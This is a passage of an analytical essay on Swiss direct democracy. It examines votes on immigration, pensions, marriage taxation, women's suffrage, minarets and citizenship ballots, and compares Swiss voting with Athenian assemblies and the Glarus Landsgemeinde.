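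Parliament's defenders reply that voters had given two incompatible orders. The 2014 text required the government to renegotiate the treaty but gave no instructions in case the EU refused. During the campaign, the initiative's supporters had argued that the EU would negotiate because it had its own interest in the agreements. Anyone who believed them was voting for both quotas and the treaty. A parliament or an AI carrying out the order would have had to guess which of the two these voters would rather give up.

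Voters could also have forced a referendum on the 2016 law and rejected it, overruling parliament. The People's Party chose not to collect signatures, arguing correctly that defeating the law would not produce quotas either. The political scientist Nenad Stojanović tried to force a vote but did not collect enough signatures.

The 2020 result supports the defenders. If the same people had voted in 2014 and 2020, at least 12% of them must have backed quotas the first time and free movement the second. Those voters could have held both views all along. But people may well have changed their minds in six years, especially as net immigration had fallen since 2013.

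Parliament couldn't have known in 2016 how the 2020 vote would turn out, but it could have let the public choose between quotas and the treaty. Another group of citizens had already submitted an initiative to delete the quota article, and a vote on it, perhaps with a counter-proposal, would have offered that choice. The sponsors withdrew the initiative in 2017, once the mild law had removed the danger to the treaty. Parliament probably guessed correctly what most voters wanted, but it made the choice for them. The quota article is still in the constitution, with little effect on immigration from the EU.

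### The ten-million cap

On 14 June 2026 the Swiss voted on another initiative from the People's Party, "No to a Switzerland of 10 million!" The population was then about 9.1 million. The initiative would have required the government to act once the population reached 9.5 million, for example by restricting family reunification. If the population later passed ten million and other measures failed, Switzerland would have had to cancel the free-movement treaty.

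Voters rejected the cap, according to provisional results reported that afternoon in *Swiss voters reject proposal to cap population at ten million* (Wong Sak Hoi and Bradley, 2026). Swiss Spectator's *The Swiss Sustainablity Initiative in Perspective of Direct Democracy* (2026) puts the result at roughly 55% to 45%. The cap therefore did better than the 2020 initiative, although both could have ended the same treaty. One possible reason is that the cap would have delayed the decision on the treaty for years, while the 2020 initiative would have forced it almost at once.

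A yes vote doesn't show what a voter is unhappy about. In Swissinfo's *Switzerland’s referendum habit* (2026), a government worker on a packed train to Bern says she will vote for the cap because the trains are too crowded. If the cap had passed, parliament would have had to count her as a supporter, though she might have been content with more trains.

Swiss Spectator, which sympathises with the initiative, blames its defeat partly on demagoguery. It reports that opponents spent about nine million francs and supporters about 1.5 million. It also accuses the justice minister, Beat Jans, of fearmongering by calling the proposal the "chaos initiative" and predicting that hospitals would close. Some of the warnings may have been exaggerated, but the danger to the EU agreements was real, and Swiss Spectator offers no evidence that any exaggeration changed the result.

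The Swiss will have to vote again on their relationship with the EU, this time on a new package of agreements negotiated by the government. Swissinfo expects the vote as early as 2027. It is not yet clear whether the package will need a majority of cantons as well as a majority of voters. Opponents expect to do better in the small conservative cantons than in the country as a whole, so the choice of rule could decide the outcome.

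### A pension increase without the money

On 3 March 2024, 58.2% of voters approved an initiative to pay pensioners a thirteenth monthly state pension payment each year. The trade unions and the Social Democrats had proposed it. The text required the payments to begin by 2026 but specified no source of funding. On the same day, 74.7% of voters rejected a proposal to raise the retirement age to 66, which would have reduced pension costs.

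The government first wanted to fund the payment by raising value-added tax by 0.7 percentage points. A committee of the lower house thought the pension fund was healthy enough for the funding to wait, according to Swissinfo, so parliament settled the payment first. Parliament eventually agreed to raise the tax by less, from 8.1% to 8.5%. Le News' *Switzerland to vote on four federal measures in November* (2026) reports that parliament had also considered raising payroll contributions by 0.2 points but rejected the idea, which left value-added tax as the only new source of money.

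Changing this tax rate requires a constitutional amendment, so the question went back to the voters. On 29 November 2026, 55.2% of them voted no. Only two cantons, Basel-Stadt and Neuchâtel, voted in favour, according to Moneycab's *AHV-Zusatzfinanzierung wird von Volk und Ständen verworfen* (2026). The first extra payments, to about 2.7 million pensioners, were due in December.

Even a yes vote on the tax rise would not have covered the full cost of the thirteenth pension payment, which is about 4.3 billion francs a year. The federal government automatically contributes 20.2%, or nearly 0.9 billion. Le News gives the expected revenue from the tax rise as 1.4 billion, so the pension fund would still have had to provide about two billion a year. According to Swissinfo's *VAT to be increased to fund 13th Swiss pension payment*, the higher rate would also have applied only from 2028, two years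 after the payments began.

### Why two sensible votes can leave a gap

Fluri (2026) concedes in *Nein zur AHV-Finanzierung* that the two votes look contradictory at first, but argues that voters are entitled to reject a funding plan they think is bad. The main opponents of the tax rise did not ask to abolish the extra payment. The People's Party wanted the government to pay for it by cutting other spending, and the Radical-Liberals, a centre-right party, wanted structural reforms. They also argued that people could not afford higher prices.

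A minority of voters is enough to produce the gap. If the same people had voted both times, at least 13.4% of them must have supported the payment and opposed the tax. A voter in that group could have wanted to fund pensions by taxing the rich, raising payroll contributions or cutting the army. Each of these opinions is consistent, but as in the vote on arms exports, the ballot gave voters no way to express it. The other voters could also have been consistent, accepting both the payment and the tax or rejecting both.

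Voters over 65 supported the tax rise, while young people rejected it, according to *Über 65-Jährige stimmten für Mehrwertsteuererhöhung* (Manser, 2026). Some people may have wanted the money without paying for it, but that description doesn't really fit the pensioners who receive it. Young workers would have paid the higher tax for decades, and Moneycab quotes the political scientist Lukas Golder as saying that they don't know whether they will ever benefit from the pension system.

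The sponsors of the 2024 initiative share the blame. As Journal21 points out, they had claimed that the payment needed no additional funding. The pension fund was running a surplus at the time, so the claim was plausible for the first few years but not for later ones. Voters had a roughly correct cost estimate from the government, unlike the Athenians who believed in Segesta's silver.

Parliament can avoid such gaps when it writes the proposal itself. In 2022 it asked voters to raise both the retirement age for women and the value-added tax, and linked the two measures so that neither could take effect alone. Both passed, with 50.5% and 55.1% of the vote. The 2024 initiative was not linked to a tax, because its sponsors wrote the text and Swiss law did not require them to say where the money would come from. Parliament could have offered a counter-proposal that combined a pension increase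 with a tax, but it did not.

### What parliament must do now

Pensioners have a constitutional right to the thirteenth payment, so parliament can't cancel it by ordinary law. It has to find the money elsewhere or let the pension fund shrink. The social affairs minister, Elisabeth Baume-Schneider, said after the vote that the fund would fall below its legal minimum from 2027. By 2035 it would cover only half a year's costs, according to Moneycab's *Baume-Schneider zu AHV-Finanzierung* (2026).

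Studer (2026) reported in *AHV-Reform verzögert sich wegen Mehrwertsteuerabstimmung* that the government had already postponed a wider pension reform because of the November vote. Baume-Schneider now plans to set out the options in the first quarter of 2027 and send parliament a bill later that year. She has ruled nothing out, including a higher retirement age.

Every option has a difficulty that an earlier vote or debate has already exposed.

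| Option | How it could become law | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Higher retirement age | Ordinary law, subject to an optional referendum | 74.7% of voters rejected a retirement age of 66 in 2024 |
| Higher payroll contributions | Ordinary law, subject to an optional referendum | Parliament has already refused them |
| Cuts to other federal spending | Mostly budgets and ordinary laws | Parliament has struggled to agree on cuts, and the army wants more money |
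| Federal wealth tax | Constitutional amendment | 78% of voters rejected a tax on very large inheritances in 2025 |
| A different rise in value-added tax | Constitutional amendment | Voters have just rejected one |

Heimann and Kälin (2026) report in *So will die SP die 13. AHV nun finanzieren* that the Social Democrats favour the wealth tax. The vote against the inheritance tax is an imperfect guide to the wealth tax's chances, because a small annual tax might frighten fewer people than one that took half of a large estate.

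Fluri doubts that the parties will agree soon, since 2027 is an election year and each wants to stand out. The Centre party, which supported the tax rise, is also promoting an initiative to raise pensions for married couples, again without a clear source of money. If nothing changes, younger people will pay for the delay while today's pensioners receive the payment.

The gap arose because voters answered two related pension questions more than two and a half years apart. Both votes followed long campaigns, so haste was not the cause. Parliament has time to close the gap, since the fund can cover the shortfall for several years.

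### The vote that a court annulled

Some Swiss married couples pay more federal income tax than they would if unmarried, because the state adds the spouses' incomes together and the tax rate rises with income. The Christian Democrats, the main forerunner of today's Centre party, launched an initiative to end this "marriage penalty".

Voters rejected the initiative on 28 February 2016 by 1,664,224 votes to 1,609,152, or 50.8% to 49.2% (Swiss Federal Supreme Court, *Withdrawal of initiative valid after annulled popular vote*, 2020). It won 16.5 of the 23 cantonal votes and failed only because it lacked a majority of voters. It would have passed if about 27,500 people, fewer than 1% of those who voted, had switched sides.

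Before the vote, the government had said that the penalty affected 80,000 couples in which both spouses worked. In June 2018 it admitted that this was far too low and revised the estimate to 454,000, The Local reported. The first estimate had relied on old data and left out couples with children. Other campaigners had repeated it in good faith, including ILGA-Europe, a gay rights organisation that opposed the initiative, on its page *Switzerland*.

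Officials may also have known before the vote that the figure was too low. Swissvotes, a database of Swiss votes run from the University of Bern, cites a newspaper report that officials had already produced an updated estimate of 140,000 but withheld it to avoid unsettling people.

On 10 April 2019, the Federal Supreme Court annulled the vote after several people complained. It held that the government had violated citizens' constitutional right to form their opinions freely before they vote, because its information was neither objective nor transparent. The judges called the irregularities glaring, according to the summary of the ruling in the University of Zurich's *Demokratie Newsletter* (2019).

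The judges needed more than a serious mistake to annul the vote. The result was also close enough that correct figures could have changed it, and the judges found that an annulment would cause little disruption. Voters had rejected the initiative, so no law had changed and nobody had rearranged their affairs in response.

The court did not have to prove that the initiative would have passed, and it is uncertain whether it would have. Couples who paid the penalty could have known about it without an official estimate. Some people opposed the initiative because it defined marriage as a union between a man and a woman, an objection unrelated to the number of couples. The initiative would also have written joint taxation into the constitution. According to the Swiss Parliament, Switzerland could then have introduced separate taxation of spouses only by amending the constitution again.

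### How rare annulment is

This was the first time the Federal Supreme Court had annulled a federal vote, as Tschentscher, Gutmann and Ruchti (2019) noted in a yearbook on direct democracy. Some newspapers worried about the precedent. The *Tribune de Genève*, quoted by Swissinfo, warned that the judges had opened a "Pandora's box".

So far the court has used this power sparingly. In 2008 voters approved a corporate tax reform with just 50.5%, after the government gave them a misleading picture of the revenue it would cost. The judges criticised the government in 2011 but let the result stand, because companies had already relied on the new law. In December 2024, with the reform already in effect, they also refused to annul the 2022 vote on women's retirement age, which opponents had challenged after officials admitted errors in their pension forecasts.

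Misled voters therefore have a better chance of a second vote if they rejected a proposal than if they approved it. The rule protects people who have planned around a law, but it protects misled voters least when a false claim has led to change. It would not have helped the Athenians, who discovered Segesta's lie only after their fleet had sailed.

### What became of the marriage tax

After the annulment, the people who had complained that officials misled them never got to vote again on the same text. The Swiss Federal Council (2019) formally revoked the 2016 result that June, and members of parliament proposed repeating the vote or debating the initiative again. The sponsors withdrew the initiative instead. Some citizens challenged the withdrawal, but the Swiss Federal Supreme Court upheld it in October 2020.

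The Radical-Liberal women's organisation had meanwhile launched an initiative to tax each spouse separately instead. Parliament responded with a law to the same effect, which both chambers passed narrowly, according to Spear's. Opponents forced a referendum, and on 8 March 2026 voters approved the law with 54.3% in favour. Deloitte's *Switzerland Abolishes “Marriage Penalty” in Historic Referendum* notes that the reform carries out a Federal Supreme Court ruling from more than forty years earlier.

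The Centre still preferred joint taxation and went ahead with a new initiative, under which the authorities would have calculated a couple's tax both jointly and separately and charged the lower amount. On 29 November 2026, 58.9% of voters rejected it, and 20.5 of the 23 cantonal votes went against it. If it had passed, parliament would have had to reconcile it with the law that voters had approved eight months earlier, much as it once had to reconcile immigration quotas with free movement.

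The two votes of 2026 were consistent with each other, unlike the two on pensions. Voters chose separate taxation and then voted against replacing it. If the 2016 initiative had passed, the constitution would have forbidden the reform they chose ten years later.

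## Women, Muslims and immigrants in Swiss popular votes

Even a patient and consistent electorate can keep excluding the same people. People who lost the 2016 vote on the marriage tax had other chances to vote on the subject, but Swiss women had no federal vote before 1971. Most of the people affected by the votes on minarets and citizenship were foreigners, who could not vote either.

### Women's suffrage

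Emilie Kempin-Spyri, the first woman in Switzerland to earn a law degree, asked the courts to rule that the term "Swiss citizens" included women. They refused in 1887, according to the Swiss Democracy Foundation's *Swiss Democracy Passport*. Women's suffrage then required a constitutional amendment, which had to pass a popular vote open only to men. Men rejected the amendment in 1959 and approved it on 7 February 1971, with 65.7% in favour. Men alone had decided the first 224 federal votes. Women had been voting in New Zealand since 1893 and in Finland since 1906.

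The women who stood to gain from the amendment could not vote for it, sign an initiative or vote out a politician who opposed it. If, for example, 40% of men and 65% of women favour a change, it passes with 52.5% when equal numbers of men and women vote, but loses by 20 points when only men vote. Nobody can know how Swiss women would have voted in 1959, but they could affect the result only by persuading men.

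Men decided whether women could vote in other countries too, but there a parliament elected by men could usually decide alone. In Switzerland the male voters also had to agree. The popular vote directly caused the twelve-year delay after 1959, when voters rejected an amendment that parliament had already approved. It was only partly to blame for the much longer delay before that. The Swiss Democracy Foundation points out that the government, parliament and the courts had all passed up many opportunities to let women vote.

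Appenzell Innerrhoden, one of the two cantons that still hold open-air assemblies, kept women out of cantonal and local votes until 1990, when the Federal Supreme Court ruled the exclusion unconstitutional. The court could overrule the canton's male voters because the federal constitution ranks above cantonal law.

### The minaret ban

About 400,000 Muslims lived in Switzerland in 2009, according to Hirter and Vatter's survey report, *Analyse der eidgenössischen Abstimmungen vom 29. November 2009*. They had about 160 mosques, cultural centres and prayer rooms. Four had minarets, which were not used for the call to prayer. After Muslims applied to build minarets in three municipalities, politicians from the Swiss People's Party and a small Christian party launched an initiative to ban new ones.

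The Swiss government opposed the initiative to ban minarets, arguing that it violated equality before the law and freedom of religion. Parliament also recommended a no vote, by 132 to 51 in the lower house and 36 to 3 in the upper (Schwaller 2019, *Überraschendes Ja zur Minarett-Initiative*). Most parties, the churches, the unions and the main business federation agreed. On 29 November 2009, 57.5% of voters approved the ban. Only the cantons of Geneva, Vaud, Neuchâtel and Basel-Stadt voted against it.

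Two weeks earlier, a poll had found 53% against the ban, 37% in favour and 10% undecided, according to Swissinfo's *Minaret challengers gain ground ahead of ballot*. Even if everyone undecided had voted yes, support would have reached only 47%. Migration Information Source reports that Claude Longchamp, the head of the polling institute, suggested voters may have lied about their intentions. Others may have changed their minds. When Hirter and Vatter's interviewers questioned 722 voters afterwards, 31% said they had decided in the two weeks before the vote.

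The vote doesn't look impulsive, though. In the same survey, 48% said they had decided at least six weeks ahead. The Swiss have also kept the ban since.

The charge of demagoguery is stronger, though it is hard to show that demagoguery changed the result. The poster supporting the minaret ban showed missile-shaped minarets standing on a Swiss flag, next to a heavily veiled woman. It appealed to fear, and opponents put up few posters of their own. But only 54% of those who voted for the ban agreed that mosques and minarets harboured extremists. Their most common reason was to oppose a symbol of Islamisation, and just 15% complained about Muslims living in Switzerland.

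Many supporters of the ban were not generally hostile to foreigners. Hirter and Vatter found that 38% of voters who wanted equal opportunities for foreigners supported the ban, as did 49% of those most convinced that the Swiss and Islamic ways of life were compatible. Only 36% of all voters thought the ban violated human rights.

### Why no court struck it down

The minaret ban is an article of the constitution, so no Swiss court could declare it unconstitutional. Several Muslim organisations and a former spokesman for the Geneva mosque complained to the European Court of Human Rights. According to the Federal Office of Justice's *Popular initiative against the construction of minarets*, the Swiss government replied that none of them had been refused permission to build a minaret, and that anyone who had would first need to appeal to the Swiss courts.

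The Strasbourg judges dismissed both complaints in June 2011. ECHR Blog's *Swiss Minaret Decisions* (2011) explains that they considered no applicant a victim of the ban. They treated the complaints as an *actio popularis*, a challenge that someone brings on behalf of the public without having suffered a specific injury. The judges therefore did not decide whether the ban violated human rights. Their approach makes a ban like this hard to challenge, because few communities will pay to design a minaret they know they can't build.

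The ban had limited practical effect, since the four existing minarets stayed and Muslims could still build mosques. But the constitution now contained a restriction that applied to only one religion, because Christians were still free to build church towers.

### What an initiative may not propose

Parliament could have stopped the minaret initiative before the vote by declaring it invalid. But the initiative banned only minarets, so it easily satisfied the rule limiting an initiative to one subject (unity of subject matter). That rule protects voters rather than minorities, by preventing a committee from combining a popular tax cut with an unpopular ban and forcing people to accept or reject both.

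The main limit on the content of an initiative is mandatory international law, a small set of rules that no state may set aside. Switzerland has also signed treaties that guarantee freedom of religion and forbid discrimination, but an initiative may conflict with most treaty obligations and still be valid. Schwaller writes that the government considered the minaret initiative valid even though it acknowledged that the ban was incompatible with both guarantees. Some members of parliament proposed invalidating the initiative, but only the left supported them in the lower house, and two-thirds of the upper house voted against the proposal.

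According to the Swiss Democracy Foundation, Parliament has invalidated only four of the roughly 370 initiatives that reached it. In doubtful cases, it usually lets the people decide. The limits on initiatives may have more effect than this number shows, since a committee that expects its initiative to be invalidated can change the text before collecting signatures. But they did not stop the minaret ban, even though the government itself had said the ban violated basic rights.

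### Citizenship by local ballot

Foreigners who want to become Swiss need the approval of the municipality where they live. During the period Jens Hainmueller and Dominik Hangartner studied, applicants generally had to have lived in Switzerland for twelve years. Federal and cantonal authorities checked their records, and local officials interviewed them. In most municipalities the citizens then voted on each applicant, usually by a show of hands at a local assembly. A few municipalities used secret ballots.

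*Who Gets a Swiss Passport?* (Hainmueller and Hangartner 2013) examined 2,429 of these secret ballots, held in 44 municipalities between 1970 and 2003. Before each vote, citizens received a leaflet describing the applicant's origin, job, education, language skills and integration. The researchers collected the leaflets from local archives, so they could compare applicants using nearly the same information the voters had.

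On average, 37% of voters voted against an applicant, and about a quarter of applicants were rejected. An applicant's origin affected the vote more than anything else in the leaflet. The table compares applicants from each region with otherwise similar applicants from northern and western Europe in the same municipality.

| Applicant's origin | Difference in share of "no" votes | Difference in chance of rejection |
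|---|---|---|
| Former Yugoslavia | +14.6 points | +30 points |
| Turkey | +13.3 points | +29 points |
| Other non-European countries | +6.9 points | +2 points |
| Other central and eastern Europe | +6.2 points | +9 points |
| Asia | +3.3 points | −7 points |
| Southern Europe | −1.4 points | −1 point |

The higher rejection of people from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia was statistically significant, but the small differences for southern Europeans and the differences for Asians and other non-Europeans could be due to chance. Being born in Switzerland reduced the "no" vote by only about two points, and speaking the local dialect perfectly made no significant difference.

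Hainmueller and Hangartner found that the penalties were about the same in large towns, where few voters would have met the applicant, as in smaller ones. If voters had been acting on things they knew about their neighbours that the leaflets left out, the penalties should have been smaller in the large towns.

Voters may also have used origin to guess how well someone had integrated. Good jobs and schooling helped applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia but not those from northern and western Europe, which fits this explanation. But the origin penalty was almost three times as large in the municipalities most hostile to immigration as in the least hostile. The researchers attribute roughly 40% of the penalty to guesses about integration and 60% to dislike of particular groups.

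Voters discriminated more against people from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia as more of them arrived in the 1990s, while discrimination against southern Europeans faded.

In a 2008 poll, 88% of Swiss voters said that origin should not affect decisions on citizenship, according to Washington Monthly's *Xenophobia and Citizenship in Switzerland* (2013). The poll covered the whole country and came after the citizenship ballots had ended, so its respondents may have held different views from the people who voted in those ballots. But people may also be more willing to discriminate in a secret ballot than to admit it to an interviewer, as Longchamp suspected after the minaret vote.

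By rejecting immigrants they thought too foreign, voters made it harder for them to integrate. Hainmueller and his colleagues later compared immigrants who had narrowly won their ballots with similar people who had narrowly lost. The winners became much better integrated in the long run, and the most marginalised groups benefited most.

### When councils took over

In July 2003 the Federal Supreme Court ruled that secret ballots on citizenship were unconstitutional. Rejected applicants had a right to appeal, so whoever turned them down had to give reasons, which voters in a secret ballot cannot do. Many assemblies that voted by show of hands tried to comply by treating objections raised at the meeting as the reasons. In 2004 the court said it would tolerate this only temporarily. About 600 municipalities in the sample eventually handed the decision to their elected councils.

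The change made it possible to compare voters with politicians. In *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?*, Hainmueller and Hangartner (2019) tracked the naturalisation rate, the share of eligible foreigners who became citizens each year, in about 1,400 municipalities from 1991 to 2009. The rate averaged 2% where citizens decided, and rose by about 1.2 percentage points, or 60%, when councils took over. Within three years, the increase exceeded 100%.

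The researchers had no data on what share of applications each municipality approved, so a rise in the rate could have come from more people applying. But an increase in applications can't explain the immediate jump, because an application took three to five years to reach a vote. A general change in the treatment of immigrants is also an unlikely cause, because the rate didn't jump in municipalities that kept popular votes, or among people married to Swiss citizens, whose applications a federal office decided.

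The increase was similar whether citizens had previously voted by secret ballot or in an assembly, so meeting in public and often questioning the applicant in person apparently did little to make voters fairer.

The same voters elected the councillors, who were probably not much more tolerant. Hainmueller and Hangartner think councillors accepted more people mainly because they had to justify each rejection and a court could review their reasons. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia gained the most. The switch to councils had a large effect where the People's Party was strong and almost none where it was weak. Naturalisation rates also rose in the year after rejected applicants won appeals, but only where councils decided. More tolerant councillors could explain the overall rise, but they would explain these differences less easily.

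### Parliaments and rejected initiatives

Legislatures have also mistreated minorities. Matsusaka, whom Hainmueller and Hangartner quote, pointed out in 2005 that legislatures passed almost all the segregation laws of the American South. Elected representatives also interned Japanese Americans during the Second World War. He saw no convincing evidence that direct democracy undermined minority rights more often than legislatures did.

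The Swiss naturalisation study provides such evidence for one kind of decision, because voters and politicians answered the same question in the same places. The finding may not extend to the national parliament, which is under less pressure to be fair because Swiss judges cannot strike down federal laws, whereas councils had to satisfy the courts. But parliament supported women's suffrage in 1959 and opposed the minaret ban in 2009, and voters overruled it both times.

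Swiss voters have shown tolerance in rejecting some initiatives aimed at immigrants. Hainmueller and Hangartner report that 64% voted against a 2008 People's Party initiative to let municipalities bring back secret ballots on citizenship and to abolish the right of appeal. This is good evidence of tolerance because most voters had nothing to lose from restoring the ballots. Their votes against ending free movement and capping the population are weaker evidence, because those votes also protected Switzerland's agreements with the EU.

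Voters in the political centre opposed the People's Party by about two to one in that 2008 vote, then supported the minaret ban by the same margin the next year, so they evidently did not always side against foreigners. But one defeat for Muslims was enough to put the ban in the constitution, and removing it would take another double majority. More than 80% of the Muslims living in Switzerland in 2009 were foreigners and had no vote.

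## Why Swiss votes have been calmer than Athenian ones

Swiss voters have made decisions that were unfair or hard to carry out, but nothing in the federal record resembles the Athenian assembly's order to kill the men of Mytilene, which it withdrew the next day. The table compares the best-known Athenian decisions with the usual course of a Swiss popular initiative.

| | Mytilene, 427 BC | Sicily, 415 BC | Arginusae generals, 406 BC | Swiss initiative |
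|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time from proposal to vote | Probably a day | Some months | Days | Usually several years |
| Who set the wording | Cleon | Unknown, but Nicias suggested the size of the force | Callixeinus and the council | A citizens' committee |
| How people voted | Show of hands | Show of hands | Urns, probably in view of others | In secret, mostly by post |
| Who carried it out | The general on the spot | The generals | City officials | Parliament and officials |
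| Who could reopen it | The assembly | The assembly | The assembly | Citizens or parliament, through a new vote |
| Could the effect be undone? | Not after the killings | Only until the enemy trapped the fleet | Not after the executions | Usually, but slowly |

Athens was also at war for most of the period when it made these decisions, while Switzerland is a neutral federal state at peace. The calmer Swiss record could therefore be due to slower rules, an elected parliament and courts, private voting or lower stakes. Comparing the two countries can't show which of these mattered, because they differ in all four. Finding out requires cases in which one condition changed and the others stayed much the same, and each country has a few.

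### Time before the vote

If rules that slow decisions down keep voters calm, voters should regret their quick decisions more often than their slow ones, whether they vote in a crowd or at home.

It is hard to tell from Athens whether slower procedures make votes calmer. After 403 BC a new law took at least a month to pass, though the assembly could still decide on war by decree in a day. No surviving historian describes the meetings of the later fourth century as closely as Thucydides described those of the Peloponnesian War, so a mistake as bad as the Mytilene decree could have left little trace. Athens had also lost its empire by then, and with it most of the occasions for punishing rebel cities, so even if the assembly did become calmer, the new rules may not have been the reason.

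Delay had mixed effects in the fifth-century cases. One night was enough to save most of the Mytilenians, but the interval before the second meeting on the Arginusae generals made the citizens angrier. The Athenians considered Segesta's appeal for months and still sailed to Sicily.

The delay before a vote has not always made Swiss voters more moderate. Support for the fireworks ban apparently fell before the vote, while support for the minaret ban seems to have grown. Delay gives people time to drop an idea they like only briefly, but it doesn't protect anyone from a majority that keeps wanting the same thing.

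### A quick decision in Glarus

The canton of Glarus still decides by open-air assembly (*Landsgemeinde*). Its citizens usually settle ten to twenty questions a year, on subjects such as taxes, schools and health care, and any eligible voter can propose an amendment on the spot. According to the website Swiss Federalism, the institutions of ancient Athens were not very different from those of Glarus and Appenzell. But Glarus has no empire and cannot declare war, so it shows how quick decisions by a crowd turn out when much less is at stake.

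On 7 May 2006 the cantonal government of Glarus asked the assembly to merge 25 municipalities into ten, because many were too small to find the money and staff they needed. Fourteen people spoke, for more than an hour in total, according to the canton's *Memorial für die ausserordentliche Landsgemeinde des Kantons Glarus 2007* (2007). The fourth speaker, a private citizen, proposed three municipalities instead. He argued that such a large merger would affect everyone, so no village need feel singled out, and that on the government's own figures it would save two million francs more than the plan for ten. The assembly voted five times, choosing three municipalities over ten and then three over no merger. Swissinfo reported that 6,000 people attended and that the result caused general surprise.

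Nothing suggests that demagoguery won the vote. A year later, officials estimated that three municipalities would save about 6 million francs a year and ten would save 4.5 million, so the speaker had overstated the difference only slightly. Hirter (2024) notes in *Fusion zu drei Gemeinden im Kanton Glarus* that the Social Democrats had already promoted his idea, and Kanton Glarus lists three municipalities among the options that people had discussed beforehand. But parliament had recommended ten, so citizens who were happy with that number and stayed at home had no say in the choice of three.

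Opponents went to the Federal Supreme Court, which dismissed two complaints, and both chambers of the federal parliament approved the change to the cantonal constitution. In 2007 the opponents collected more than 2,000 signatures and forced a special assembly on whether to annul the merger. They called the 2006 decision ill-considered and completely unprepared. They also cited an article of the cantonal constitution that required affected municipalities to decide on changes to their own boundaries, and complained that the 2006 booklet did not mention it.

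The special assembly met on 25 November 2007. Kanton Glarus' *Protokoll der ausserordentlichen Landsgemeinde vom 25. November 2007* (2007) summarises eighteen speeches, eight for annulling the merger. The head of the government, who chaired the meeting, asked people to listen without applauding or jeering. Opponents said that nobody had consulted the villages and that the promised savings were an illusion. One read out an economist's opinion that the merger was "Riesenblödsinn" (utter nonsense). Government and parliament, which had wanted ten municipalities, now defended three. Attendance was high, and according to Hirter the citizens confirmed the merger by a very clear majority.

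The 2006 decision was therefore not impulsive by this test. A crowd adopted a radical amendment within hours, but eighteen months later, after hearing the case against it at length, a crowd in the same place still supported it.

There are reasons not to make too much of the confirmation. The Schweizerischer Gemeindeverband, the association of Swiss municipalities, reports that critics still called the first vote an accident and thought citizens had voted in 2007 mainly to defend the assembly against the charge that it couldn't handle complex problems. Supporters did campaign with the slogan "ds Wort gilt", roughly "our word counts". Officials had also spent well over a year preparing the merger, and turning back would have wasted some of that work. But anyone at the special assembly could have proposed a different number of municipalities, and nobody did.

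The vote was quick, but the three municipalities did not officially start work until 1 January 2011, more than four and a half years after the first decision. Opponents had time to go to court, collect signatures and argue their case again before any municipality disappeared. In Athens, the Mytilenians had only a day in which the decision against them could be reconsidered, and the generals had no time at all.

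The merger has had mixed results. *Fusions-Check zeigt insgesamt positive Entwicklung der drei Glarner Gemeinden seit Fusion*, an evaluation by the Swiss technical college HTW Chur, finds positive trends on most measures but room for improvement in citizens' participation. *The Impact of Radical Constitutional Change on Political Participation* compares Glarus with other cantons and estimates that the merger reduced turnout by 4.4 to 5.5 percentage points, with no recovery after eight years.

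Schaub (2023) calculates in *Landsgemeindedemokratie jenseits von Stolz und Vorurteil* that the Glarus assembly approves just over 90% of bills as parliament wants them, amends 7% and rejects fewer than 2%. In more than twenty years it has passed only one initiative unchanged against parliament's wishes. A single voter can launch an initiative in Glarus, so this caution can't be due to the high signature requirements for federal votes.

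### Voting in front of neighbours

If crowds make people rash, assemblies and secret ballots should decide the same question differently. In *The Effect of Open Voting on Local Democracy*, Strebel and el-Wakil compared 1,477 Swiss local votes since 1999 on whether a municipality should merge with others. Citizens made 452 of these decisions in open assemblies and nearly all the others by secret ballot. Assembly votes were less divided and agreed more often with local leaders, but a smaller share of citizens took part.

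Strebel and el-Wakil suspect that people in the assemblies felt pressure to conform, and they advise against open votes on divisive subjects. Alternatively, debate may have persuaded some doubters, opponents may have stayed at home, or municipalities that expected a bitter dispute may have been more likely to choose a ballot. In any case, the crowds were no more rebellious than people voting alone. That counts against the idea that crowds are reckless by nature, although a crowd that follows its leaders will be reckless if they are.

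Citizens of Glarus vote openly on cantonal business and secretly on federal questions, and they report little pressure in either setting. *Democracy Beyond Secrecy* (Mueller, Gerber and Schaub, 2021) presents survey responses from about 800 of them. About 95% said they had never felt pressure when voting by secret ballot, and the share was only slightly lower for the open assembly. Fewer than 1% felt it often or always under either system. In the assembly, 74% said they never looked at how others were voting before raising their own hands, and about a quarter said they rarely did. Women and young people reported looking more often.

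The survey's respondents were volunteers with an unusual interest in politics, so it probably missed some of the people whom open voting puts off. Schaub considers it undisputed that some citizens feel unfree at the assembly and that others stay away for that reason, but thinks nobody can reliably say how many. Mueller and colleagues also point out that conditions in Glarus favour open voting, because a welfare state makes people less dependent on their neighbours and independent courts can punish threats and bribery.

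Attendance at Swiss assemblies is low. Mueller and colleagues put it at 7% to 14% of the electorate, usually 2,000 to 3,000 people, well below Fontana's figure of 5,000. Schaub reports that people with low incomes and young people seem to attend about as often as others, although both groups are under-represented in Swiss secret ballots. Schaub and Rochat (2025), in *Assembly Democracy between Social Selectivity and Equality*, find that neither assemblies nor ballots are consistently more inclusive.

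Speeches affect the result. In a survey on two disputed Glarus bills, a third of voters decided only during the debate, and more than a tenth changed their position. This could easily decide a close vote, so a skilled demagogue could benefit. But more than half of those surveyed also heard new arguments, for both sides, as a debate is meant to provide. Campaigns can also change people's minds when the ballot is secret.

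Glarus also shares the Athenian problem of judging a majority by eye. Schaub cites research on Swiss assemblies showing that observers can be sure which side is larger only when it has about 60% of the votes. The Glarus constitution rules out a count, so the chair may occasionally declare that a side with 40% has won. In close votes the authorities' side wins about half the time, which suggests the chairs are not cheating.

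Communities that vote openly in much the same way can still have different politics. National Geographic's *No polls, no machines, just hands in the air* contrasts Glarus, which gave women the cantonal vote in 1971, with Appenzell Innerrhoden, where men refused to do so for much longer.

Privacy seems to explain little of the Swiss calm, because about 80% of Swiss municipalities decide local matters in open assemblies rather than by secret ballot. A secret ballot could have mattered a great deal in Athens, where dissent was sometimes dangerous, as in 411 and 406 BC, though it would not have protected men who spoke in the assembly.

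### Parliament and the courts

When Swiss municipalities transferred decisions on citizenship from popular votes to elected councils, far more people became citizens, even though the voters were the same. This happened whether residents had previously voted in an assembly or by secret ballot. Since the country was at peace throughout, this is strong evidence that the representatives and the courts watching them changed the outcome.

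But the votes against immigrants were not impulsive, since voters had turned applicants down for decades. The councils made the decisions fairer but did not make them more carefully considered.

Parliament probably does more to prevent hasty decisions before a vote than after it. It can offer a counter-proposal, as it did on the supply of cash, and it writes laws knowing that opponents can force a referendum. Kübler adds that being able to force a vote makes protest more peaceful, because collecting signatures can look more promising than throwing stones. The government often lost referendums before 1900 under much the same rules, so these habits took time to develop.

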